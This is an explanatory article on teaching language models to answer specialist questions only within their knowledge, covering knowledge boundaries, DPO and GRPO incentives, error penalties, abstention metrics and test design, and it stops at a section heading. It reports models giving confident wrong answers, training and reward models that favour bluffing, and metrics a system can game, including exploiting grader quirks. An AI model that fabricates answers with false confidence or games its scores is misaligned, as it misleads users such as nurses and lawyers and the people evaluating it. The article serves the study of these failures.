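# Teaching Language Models to Answer Specialist Questions Only Within Their Knowledge

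## What a knowledge boundary is and why models answer beyond it

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Clinics, law firms and support desks use these models to answer specialist questions, but the models often respond to questions they cannot answer correctly in the same tone as questions they can. A model's *knowledge boundary* is the line between the questions it can answer correctly and those it cannot. Researchers try to find this boundary for a given model and field, then train the model to answer the questions within it and decline the rest.

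Suppose an engineer asks a model for the higher heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, in million British thermal units (Btu) per short ton, to one decimal place. This value is roughly the heat the fuel gives off when it burns completely. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions, uses this question to illustrate its grading. The correct answer is 24.8. The response "28.0 million Btu per short ton" is wrong, but the unit is right, the figure is plausible, and nothing in its wording suggests that it might be wrong. A response that expresses uncertainty about the exact value and points to a reference table counts as no attempt. The benchmark also has a separate grade for partly correct answers, such as a rounded "25". Leaving that grade aside, there are three outcomes: correct, wrong and abstained. An *abstention* is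 a response that declines to give an answer, such as "I don't know". A *confident error* is a wrong answer given with no sign of doubt.

A simple question can elicit a confident error from a chatbot. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three popular chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None gave the correct answer, the Production Guild of Great Britain, and none abstained.

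### What is different about specialist questions

Kalai and colleagues contrast a wrong guess about an acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity limit. Many errors in medicine, law and engineering are more like the elevator error. Specialist facts are also harder for a model to learn, because models train mainly on broad public text. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) collects studies in which models gave imprecise biomedical advice and misstated legal facts because they lacked detailed knowledge. Some facts, such as a manufacturer's internal fault codes, may never have appeared in public text. Others change over time, and a model may give an outdated version. The same survey reports that Llama 2 tended to give information from years such as 2019, even though its training data reached into 2022.

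People who ask a model a question often cannot check the answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested how wording affects their trust, using a game about obscure national capitals chosen so that players would not know the answers. The 25 participants saw only the opening words of a response and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on plain openings with no marker of confidence just as often, so a wrong answer can mislead readers without sounding confident. When the opening hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

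Other groups played 50 rounds with feedback. In one group, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but confidently worded. These players still scored only 86% in the later rounds, where the wording matched the correctness of the answers. Players who had seen needless hedging instead recovered to 98%. Trivia players are not patients or clients, but they too had to judge answers without knowing the correct one.

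### Defining the boundary

A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and fail in another, which makes it unclear whether the model knows the answer. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this in its definition by considering all the questions that could express a piece of knowledge. The model passes on a wording if it gives the correct answer a probability greater than a threshold ε, which is set above 0.5.

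The coke fact can be tested with many wordings, such as "What is the higher heating value of coal coke?", "How many million Btu are in a short ton of coke, on a higher-heating-value basis?", or a fuel table with a blank to fill in. If the model answers every wording correctly, the knowledge is *prompt-agnostic*. If it answers only some correctly, the knowledge is *prompt-sensitive*. If it answers none correctly, Yin and colleagues call the knowledge unanswerable for that model. They place a fact inside the boundary if the model answers at least one wording correctly.

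Because nobody can test every wording of a question, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* separates what a model has been shown to know from what it could know. The *outward* boundary contains what the model gets right on all the wordings tested. The wider *parametric* boundary contains whatever at least one possible wording could draw out of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *universal* boundary surrounds both and contains what humans know and can put into questions and answers. People know the facts that lie between the parametric and universal boundaries, but the model does not.

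The gap between the outward and parametric boundaries can be large. Yin and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a set of general facts. It answered 34% correctly with one randomly chosen wording, 55% when success on any of the available paraphrases counted, and 71% when an algorithm searched for the best wording. On one set of deliberately false "facts", the same search reached only 3.4%, against 1.3% for a single wording, so it mostly found knowledge the model already had and seldom forced answers out. These percentages come from a small, old model and don't describe current ones.

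Whether a model can recall a fact still depends on how it is asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that originally preceded it. They counted it as *known* only if the model usually answered four questions about it correctly, two phrasings in each direction (for instance, where a band played its first gig, and which band played its first gig there). The frontier models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. Across the study, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly.

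The Wikipedia result gives no reason to think that a model has encoded a firm's service manual, because Wikipedia is text that developers make sure to train on. Still, some questions that look out of reach for a specialist system need only a better prompt or more reasoning, so labeling a question as unanswerable by a model is valid only for a given wording and reasoning setting. People who build training data therefore replace the ideal definition with a stated test, usually repeated sampling of the model's answers.

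### Other reasons to decline

A model may have good grounds to decline a question that have nothing to do with its knowledge boundary. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention, separate the model's confidence in its answer from whether the query has an answer at all, and both from whether answering would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. Commercial systems add a rule about permitted subjects. The differences show up in what would remove the obstacle, here for an imaginary assistant at a coke plant:

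| Question | Obstacle | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the higher heating value of coal coke? | This model lacks the figure | A better model, or a document that contains it |
| Can you draft my wedding speech? | The operator limits the assistant to plant matters | A change of policy |
| What is the heating value of "the usual batch"? | The question leaves out which batch | A follow-up question to the user |
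| What will coke cost on this day in ten years? | Nobody knows | Nothing available today |

The wedding speech is the case most easily confused with ignorance. The model could write it, so a test of what the model knows would mark the request as answerable. A topic filter would let the coke question through because it is on topic. A system that must stay both on topic and within its knowledge therefore needs a separate check for each.

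### How training changes what a model answers

Developers first *pretrain* a model to predict the next token across a large body of text, which produces a *base model*. They then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which includes the methods for teaching abstention.

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), a model learns to imitate target responses that developers supply for a set of questions. Training makes each token of the target more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. A target of "I don't know" makes that response more likely on that question and similar ones, but SFT does not mark any response as bad.

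A *preference pair* does. It consists of one question and two responses, one marked as preferred and one as rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such pairs to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores responses as the human raters would, and then train the assistant to earn high scores. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. For one pair the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is:

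L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

The question is x, the preferred response is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response y given question x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability assigned by the reference model, a frozen copy from before the training. Each fraction measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's probability. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer chooses β, a positive number that keeps the model closer to the reference when it is larger. Training averages L over all the pairs.

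At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response while halving that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it also falls when both responses become less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The formula has no term for truth, so pairs that prefer a bluff to "I don't know" teach the model to bluff as efficiently as the opposite pairs teach it to say "I don't know".

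*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from researchers at DeepSeek in 2024, needs no pairs. For each question:

1. The model generates a group of responses.
2. A rule or a grader gives each response a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and, in the standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*.
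4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable, with limits on how far the model may move in one step.

Suppose the group contains one lucky correct guess, two wrong answers and one "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. The lucky guess gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each, so training discourages the abstention just as much as each wrong answer.

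### Why base models produce falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace some errors back to pretraining. They imagine a sorting task: given an even mix of valid statements and random plausible errors, decide which are valid. Any language model can serve as the sorter, by accepting a statement whenever the probability it gives to that statement exceeds a certain cut-off. They then prove that a model which sorts badly must also generate errors:

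error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. For birthdays the ratio is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates. δ measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the probability the model puts on the statements above the cut-off and their true share in the data, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. If no pattern in the data distinguishes a true birthday from a false one, the sorter fails and the generator errs. A related bound says that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

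Rare specialist facts seem similar to birthdays in this respect, except that some can be inferred. A pharmacologist can infer something about a drug from its class, and a model may do the same. The bound also doesn't explain some familiar errors. Kalai and colleagues note that models invent book and article references even though real ones usually appear many times online, and they attribute this to how poorly a neural network stores such lists. Most importantly, the result covers only base models. A system that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no such errors, and post-training could in principle move a model in that direction.

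### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including abstentions. A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, so even a guess with a 2% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A penalty for wrong answers would change this calculation. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a passable response that contains invented facts. Access to a search engine does not change the argument, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search fails to find the answer.

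In a 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues test how ranking models by accuracy affects model selection. They gave four frontier models from late 2025 a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they do not. On 4,326 short factual questions, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% and correct answers from 71% to 61%. Because accuracy fell for all four models, a developer who ranks systems by accuracy would reject the safeguard in each case.

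That is good evidence that accuracy scores penalize caution, but weaker evidence that they made today's models guess, because the experiment didn't compare otherwise identical models trained under different scoring rules. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly notes that the 2025 analysis names both missing capability and bad incentives as causes without separating the two empirically.

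*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account altogether, arguing that a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) must always generate a continuation and has no mechanism for withholding one. But "I don't know" is itself a continuation, and models do produce it. When Jackson and colleagues told 36 models to answer only if confident, one model attempted just 42% of the questions. There is still doubt about whether a model produces those words on the right questions.

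### Raters and reward models mark down doubt

The scoring argument explains why a model attempts an answer, but it explains less about the answer's tone, which the preferences of human raters help explain. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of model outputs and another group mark specific faults. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, far more than factual error did. They then instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously and compared the crowdworkers' marks with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the text was assertive. Perceived assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, though the study could not determine which caused the other. The tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to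 guides, so specialists who grade answers in their own field might do better.

*Relying on the Unreliable* examined data sets of human preferences and found that raters preferred plain statements and marked down hedging, which appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Raters did not favor expressions of certainty either, which were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). These differences are small, but a reward model trained on such data gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

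Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top model in a standard ranking. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the hedge came before the correct answer, their accuracy in identifying it fell by 22.6% on average. An assistant trained to score well with such a model would learn to drop its hedges whether or not it was right.

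A hedged answer is still an answer, so this evidence bears only indirectly on abstention. Hosking and colleagues' finding on refusals is more directly relevant. Rater preferences also can't explain guessing in a model rewarded by an automatic check against an answer key, because no rater is involved. The scoring argument applies in full to such a model, as in the GRPO example with the lucky guess.

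Under both accounts, a model may still have the information it needs to abstain. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probability the model gave to an answer matched how often that answer was right. Afterwards, the match was visibly worse. GPT-4 is an old model and multiple choice is an easy format, but in this case the model's probabilities were a usable signal of likely error before post-training, and post-training made them less reliable.

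## Setting the cost of a wrong answer and scoring the results

Accuracy scores reward guessing because they count a wrong answer the same as an abstention. A team that wants a model to abstain when it should has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. The team needs to decide this before any testing or training because it determines how likely an answer must be to be right before the model should give it.

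### From penalty to threshold

Give a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, where λ (lambda) is the *error penalty*. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is the better choice when p − λ(1 − p) is above 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + λ) > λ, or:

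p > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the *answer threshold*. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) train models with these rewards in *Honesty over Accuracy*, but the rule is much older than language models. Ravikumar (2026) traces it in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on recognition systems that may reject an input.

| Error penalty λ | Answer threshold | Average score for an answer with a 90% chance of being right |
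|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −9.1 |

The formula can also be rearranged to find λ from a threshold t, as λ = t / (1 − t). A team that wants answers only when they are at least 95% likely to be right is implicitly setting λ at 19. At high thresholds, small changes in t correspond to large changes in λ. Raising λ from 5 to 100 increases the threshold by only 16 percentage points, but it cuts the tolerable chance of error from one in 6 to one in 101.

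Kalai and colleagues express the same rule as a reward, which they find easier to explain in a prompt. An abstention earns t, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. The best decisions are the same on both scales, but the scores look very different. At λ = 9, a score of −0.5 on the penalty scale becomes 0.85 on the reward scale, which can look good even though a model that always abstains gets 0.9. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives results on both scales for this reason.

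### Choosing λ for a clinic, a law office and a support desk

Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published guidance only ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Any λ above 0 fits that ranking, so the guidance doesn't determine a threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest λ = 100 for medical diagnosis and λ = 1 for homework help. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that look up documents before answering, uses a penalty of 4 because a company's knowledge-base assistant should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. These values reflect judgments about how a system should behave and were not calculated from recorded losses.

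A law office could estimate λ. Suppose a correct answer to a research question saves a lawyer one hour, after the time spent checking it, and a wrong answer that the lawyer catches wastes two hours. One wrong answer in twenty goes unnoticed and loses the office the equivalent of 100 hours in corrected filings and lost trust. The average wrong answer then wastes 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.9 hours, so λ is 6.9 and the threshold is 0.87. If the office stops checking, every error goes unnoticed and λ rises to about 100. The figures are invented, but they show that λ is a property of the whole working arrangement, not of the field of law. Mohamadi and colleagues likewise want λ to cover the cost of verification as well as the consequences of error.

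At a clinic, abstaining has a price too. Say that a nurse asks an assistant about a dose, and every abstention sends the question to a pharmacist. If the assistant would have been right, the referral was unnecessary: the clinic loses the benefit of the answer and also pays for the pharmacist's time. To include this cost, give abstaining its own value and compute an effective penalty:

effective λ = (value of abstaining − value of a wrong answer) / (value of a correct answer − value of abstaining)

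The numerator of λ is the harm that abstaining avoids, and the denominator is the benefit it gives up. Ravikumar shows that any three values for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer reduce to a single threshold in this way, as long as a correct answer is worth more than abstaining and a wrong answer is worth no more than abstaining. One of the scoring schemes in *I-CALM* (2026) gives +1 for a correct answer, +0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. Its effective λ is 1.4 / 0.6, or about 2.3, and its threshold is 0.70.

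If a wrong dose scores −20 and a referral −0.2, the clinic's effective λ is 16.5 and the threshold is 0.94. Without a referral penalty the threshold would be 0.95, so the pharmacist's time hardly affects it. The referral penalty matters more when errors are penalized less. If a wrong answer scores −1, the same referral penalty lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.40.

Sometimes abstaining does harm. In a suspected poisoning at night with nobody to refer the question to, for example, no answer might score −10 and a wrong one still −20. The effective λ then falls to 0.91 and the threshold to 0.48. A system with a fixed 95% rule would decline a question it had a 60% chance of getting right, although answering has the better expected score (−7.4 against −10). Giving the number of a poison center would be better than either, and adding that option changes the value of abstaining.

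A support desk gets questions about a product's colors and about charging its battery safely, and one λ can't suit both. A few classes of question, each with its own λ, are usually enough, and the desk can score each class separately.

### Metrics that need only the three outcomes

Let T be the share of all questions that a system answers correctly, F the share it answers wrongly and U the share on which it abstains, so that T + F + U = 1. Most of the metrics in use can be computed from these three numbers. A system can improve its score on any one of these metrics without gaining any knowledge.

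| Metric | Formula | Easy way to improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | T | Guess whenever unsure |
| Coverage | T + F | Answer everything |
| Conditional accuracy | T / (T + F) | Answer only the easiest questions |
| Overall error rate | F | Abstain on everything |
| Expected score at λ | T − λF | Abstain on everything, if the score is below 0 |
| Hallucination rate | F / (F + U) | Abstain on everything |
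| Reliability score | (1 − U)(1 − F) + U·T | Guess, once abstentions pass one half |

Names for these measures vary between papers. The survey by Wen and colleagues calls conditional accuracy "reliable accuracy" and the expected score at λ = 1 "effective reliability".

A system's expected score beats that of one that always abstains only if its conditional accuracy exceeds the answer threshold, as Ravikumar notes, because T − λF is above 0 exactly when T / (T + F) is above λ / (1 + λ). This is a minimum standard. At λ = 5 the threshold is about 83%, so a system with 90% conditional accuracy passes, but its answers may include a hundred that had only a 50% chance of being correct and that it should have declined to give.

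The expected score is the natural metric for choosing a system because it is the only one in the table that takes the cost of errors as an input. But a model that abstains on every question scores 0, which can be a good result. Jackson and colleagues, who use λ = 1 for their index, point out that a model that abstained on all 6,000 questions would have come fourth among the 36 they tested in 2025. Coverage should therefore always appear next to the score.

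### The "hallucination rate" is not the share of wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, the firm behind that index, also publishes a *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. The denominator includes partly correct answers, which the formula in the table leaves out. The rate describes what a model does when it fails to produce the right answer, but readers easily mistake it for the chance that an answer is wrong.

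One model's hallucination rate can be more than five times another's even though the two give wrong answers about equally often. In an invented example, the first model gets 90% of questions right and has a hallucination rate of 59%. It answers 59% of the remaining 10% wrongly, so 5.9% of all its responses are wrong. The second model gets 50% right and has a hallucination rate of 11%, so 5.5% of its responses are wrong. If the first model's accuracy rose to 95% and its hallucination rate stayed the same, it would make about half as many errors as the second.

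The comparison reverses for someone who has just received an answer. Of the answers the 90% model gives, 6.2% are wrong (5.9 out of 95.9), compared with 9.9% for the 50% model (5.5 out of 55.5). A low rate also doesn't require much knowledge. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the benchmark's current version, the model with the third-lowest rate listed is LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters.

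### The risk-coverage curve

A system that attaches a confidence score to each answer can run at many thresholds. A *risk-coverage curve* shows the results across all of them. To draw it, the tester sorts the answers from most to least confident, accepts them one at a time, and after each step records the coverage and the *risk*, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

Suppose a system answers ten questions. Ranked from most to least confident, its answers are four right, one wrong, two right, one wrong, one right and one wrong. At 40% coverage, its risk is 0. At 70% coverage, it makes one error in seven answers, a risk of 14%. At full coverage, the risk is 30%. If a manager requires at least 85% of the given answers to be right, the largest coverage that allows this is 70%.

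Some papers reduce the curve to the area under it, where lower is better. This area averages the risk over all levels of coverage, including levels nobody would choose, so it is of little use to a clinic that needs a risk below 1%. It can also hide a small group of confident errors at the left end of the curve, where a cautious service would operate.

A model that declines questions by writing "I don't know" gives a single point rather than a curve, even when scored at several values of λ, because its behavior doesn't change with λ. To compare such a model with a confidence score, Moon matches coverage. If the model declined 200 questions, the confidence-based method declines the 200 with the lowest scores, and Moon compares the correct answers lost under each method.

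### Metrics that need a label for each question

Abstention precision, recall and F1 ask whether the system abstained on the right questions. For this the tester must first mark each question as one to answer or one to decline. Wen and colleagues set out the possible results in five counts:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should answer | N1 | N2 | N3 |
| Should abstain | – | N4 | N5 |

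- Abstention precision = N5 / (N3 + N5), the share of abstentions that were appropriate.
- Abstention recall = N5 / (N2 + N4 + N5).
- Abstention F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Recall is usually defined as N5 / (N2 + N4 + N5), which counts N2, the wrong answers to questions that the system should have answered. A narrower definition, N5 / (N4 + N5), is the share of should-abstain questions that the system declined. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test in Arctic science, uses the wider definition and warns that it differs from the narrower one. For example, a system might answer 400 of 500 answerable questions correctly, get 80 wrong and decline 20. If it then declines 400 of 500 should-abstain questions and answers the other 100 wrongly, its recall is 80% on the narrow definition and 69% on the wide one. Its precision is 95%, and its F1 with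 the wide recall is 0.80.

None of the three formulas includes N1, the number of correct answers, so they don't measure whether a system is useful. F1 may also provide little information beyond recall. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), precision was close to 1 for most models on most of the data sets, and the models ranked much the same by F1 as by recall.

The labels are a bigger difficulty. In the Arctic test, they depend on the question, and the model should abstain when none of the substantive options is right. For a knowledge boundary, they depend on the model, since a question that one model should decline may be easy for another. Two models are therefore scored against different labels, so their F1 scores are not comparable. Even for a single model, the labels go out of date when training adds knowledge. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) proposes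 an F1-based measure but acknowledges that it works only if the tester knows what the model knew before the training.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) criticizes some refusal metrics because they shift whenever a model becomes more or less willing to refuse in general, even if it is no better at telling easy questions from hard ones. The paper's *Refusal Index* instead measures the correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting the question wrong if it answers. This separates the model's ability to recognize hard questions from its general willingness to refuse, but a service still needs to know how many wrong answers will reach its users.

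### What the reliability score rewards

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, and several other training studies report the reliability score, (1 − U)(1 − F) + U·T. The idea is to weigh errors heavily when a model answers a lot and correct answers heavily when it abstains a lot. Because T + F = 1 − U, the formula simplifies to:

1 − F − U²

The penalty for a wrong answer is fixed, while the penalty for each abstention starts small and grows as the model abstains more. When a model already abstains on more than half of the questions, replacing an abstention with a wrong answer raises the score. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* gives the extreme case of a test made up only of questions the model can't answer. A model that correctly abstains on all of them scores 0, while one that guesses wrongly on half scores 0.25.

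The simplified form also shows that answering one more question raises the score on average if the chance of being right is above 1 − 2U. This threshold is 0.80 for a model that abstains on 10% of questions, equivalent to λ = 4. At 25% abstention it is 0.50, or λ = 1, and at 50% it is 0. The score therefore penalizes errors less for models that abstain more. On a set of biomedical questions, Gao and colleagues report a score of 66.0 for a model that answered everything and got 34% wrong, and 63.5 for one that got 4% wrong, though few clinics would choose the first.

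### Three systems, several winners

In an example with invented numbers, a firm tests three systems on the same 1,000 questions. System A answers every question. System B declines when its confidence is low, and system C answers only when its confidence is very high.

| | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 600 | 350 | A |
| Wrong | 300 | 100 | 10 | C |
| Abstained | 0 | 300 | 640 | – |
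| Coverage | 100% | 70% | 36% | A |
| Conditional accuracy | 70% | 86% | 97% | C |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 25% | 1.5% | C |
| Reliability score | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.58 | B |
| Total score, λ = 1 | 400 | 500 | 340 | B |
| Total score, λ = 5 | −800 | 100 | 300 | C |
| Total score, λ = 100 | −29,300 | −9,400 | −650 | None |

Setting the total scores equal gives the values of λ at which the best system changes. A is best when λ is below 0.5, B between 0.5 and about 2.8, and C between about 2.8 and 35. Above 35, the firm does better with no system, because C's conditional accuracy of 97.2% is below the threshold.

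A support desk with λ = 4 would pick C, which scores 310 against B's 200. But C also hands 640 of every 1,000 questions to the staff, and the calculation so far includes no penalty for that. If the desk subtracts 0.5 points for each handover, B scores 50 and C scores −10. A manager who objects that C hardly answers anything has noticed that this penalty is missing, and the formula should include it.

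The ranking of real models also changes with the penalty λ. Ravikumar rescored published results for eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4o was second on accuracy but sixth at λ = 1. Claude 3 Sonnet, which attempted only a quarter of the questions, was seventh on accuracy but first at λ = 2. All eight models scored below 0 at both penalties. Ravikumar recommends publishing scores over a range of λ so that readers can find the ranking that fits how serious an error is for them.

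### Choosing the questions

The test questions should come from the work the system will do, such as tickets, queries to the pharmacy or research requests. None of the facts they test should appear in the training questions, even in different wording. If a training question asks for the heating value of coke and a test question asks for the same figure in other words, a correct answer doesn't show what the model knows about the rest of the field. Splitting the material by document or by fact avoids this overlap. The team also needs a third set of questions for adjusting prompts and thresholds, since a test set that has guided such choices gives inflated results.

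Test questions may also already be in a model's training data. Moon found that 86 test questions overlapped with the models' released training data, but repeating the analysis without them changed none of the main conclusions. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private and compares scores on the public and private parts. The average difference across 86 models was 0.2 points, so publishing the questions had not visibly inflated the results.

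A vague question makes the score less reliable, because a good answer may not match the reference. Jackson and colleagues used an automated process to revise or delete such questions. For example, they revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. They deleted a question about a copper mine's output because they could not make the question precise.

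They also selected for difficulty, so that the benchmark would separate the best models. A firm testing its own assistant should not do this for its main test. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed. Error rates and coverage depend on the mix of questions, so a firm can only measure the error rate its users will see by testing on a sample of the questions they actually ask. A separate set of hard or rare questions is still useful for finding weak spots.

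### How many questions

For a share F, such as the overall error rate, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(F(1 − F)/n), where n is the number of questions. System B's error rate of 10% on 1,000 questions has a margin of 1.9 percentage points. On 100 questions, the margin would be 5.9 points, too wide to tell a decent system from a poor one.

Estimating the expected score takes more questions, because a high λ magnifies every error. The variance of the score on one question is T + λ²F − (T − λF)². At λ = 5, system C's total is 300 ± 44, but B's is 100 ± 109, so the test hasn't established that B is better than a system that answers nothing. At λ = 100, C's total is about −650 ± 620 and depends almost entirely on ten wrong answers.

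A clinic that wants evidence of 99% conditional accuracy needs about 300 *answered* questions without an error, since a system that is right exactly 99% of the time would pass that test by luck only 5% of the time. If the system gets even one of the 300 wrong, the clinic needs a longer test. With C's coverage, getting 300 answers takes more than 800 questions.

Resampling gives a confidence interval for each metric without a separate formula for each one. From a test of 1,000 questions, the tester draws 1,000 at random, allowing repeats, recomputes the metric, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Moon used 2,000 draws and applied the same ones to every model, which makes comparisons fairer because a draw with many hard questions is hard for all the models. If several questions come from one document, the tester should draw whole documents instead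 of single questions, since errors on questions from the same document are likely to be correlated. Rerunning the same questions can't replace resampling. Jackson and colleagues got nearly identical index values in ten repeated runs, which shows that the models behaved consistently on those questions but not how they would do on others.

### Errors in the answer key and the grading

Ravikumar cites an audit by Gema and colleagues (2025) of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, which found errors in 6.5% of the questions overall and in 57% of those on virology. An answer key with that many errors is useless for a strict test. If only 2% of the reference answers are wrong, a flawless system that answers all 1,000 questions is marked wrong on 20 of them, and at λ = 100 it scores −1,020. The key's error rate has to be well below the error rate the test is meant to detect. For specialist questions,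 this means having experts in the field check each answer, preferably two of them working separately, and remove questions on which they can't agree.

A grader then sorts the responses into correct, wrong and abstained. Most studies use a second language model for this. Moon compared two grading methods with labels from raters, one of them a language model, who did not know which model had written a response or how either method had graded it. On 240 randomly chosen responses, the language-model grader matched the final labels 97.1% of the time. A simpler program, which compared the text with accepted answers and looked for abstention phrases in the first sentence, matched them 83.8% of the time. Two of the study's planned tests gave different results when the simpler program was used.

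Even a 3% disagreement matters, and how much depends on the kind of mistake. Marking an abstention as wrong lowers the score by λ points, and marking a correct answer as wrong lowers it by 1 + λ. At λ = 5, marking ten abstentions as wrong would cut system B's total from 100 to 50. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore counts confusions between wrong answers and abstentions separately when it checks its graders against human labels. It also uses one grader for training and another for evaluation, so that a model can't score well by exploiting quirks of the grader it trained with.

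Many responses fall between an answer and an abstention, such as "I can't be sure, but I suppose it is 25". Wen and colleagues call this partial abstention. A tester has to decide in advance whether to count such a response as an answer, based on what a user would do with it. For example, it should count as an answer if a nurse would act on the 25.

### Reporting the result

Readers can compute every metric in the first table at any λ if a report gives T, F and U, the number of questions and the instructions the model received. The instructions affect the behavior being tested. Jackson and colleagues tell models that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, while *Why RAGs Hallucinate* does not describe the scoring to them, so that it can measure the products as sold.

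Some outputs fit none of the three outcomes because they break off or ignore the required format. Mohamadi and colleagues count these as a fourth category. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* scores only the questions on which every method gave a usable output. This compares all methods on the same questions but omits failures from the scores, so the number of excluded questions belongs in the report too.

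Reports should also give the three shares for each subject, and for each language if users write in several. A legal assistant may answer contract questions well but guess on tax questions, and an average would hide the difference. Ravikumar adds the fairness concern that a system may abstain more for one group of users, either because its knowledge covers their questions less well or even though their questions are no harder. Reporting conditional accuracy with the abstention rate, for questions of matched difficulty, helps distinguish these cases.

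## Whether an existing model already abstains when it should

Training a model to abstain takes labeled questions, computing time and a new round of tests. A team may not need to do this if an off-the-shelf model already declines the right questions when its instructions allow it to. Published test results vary widely. Models from 2024 and 2025 almost never abstained on medical exam questions when given the option, while two of Google's 2026 models seldom give a wrong answer when they can't answer a factual question correctly.

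### Stating the penalty in the prompt

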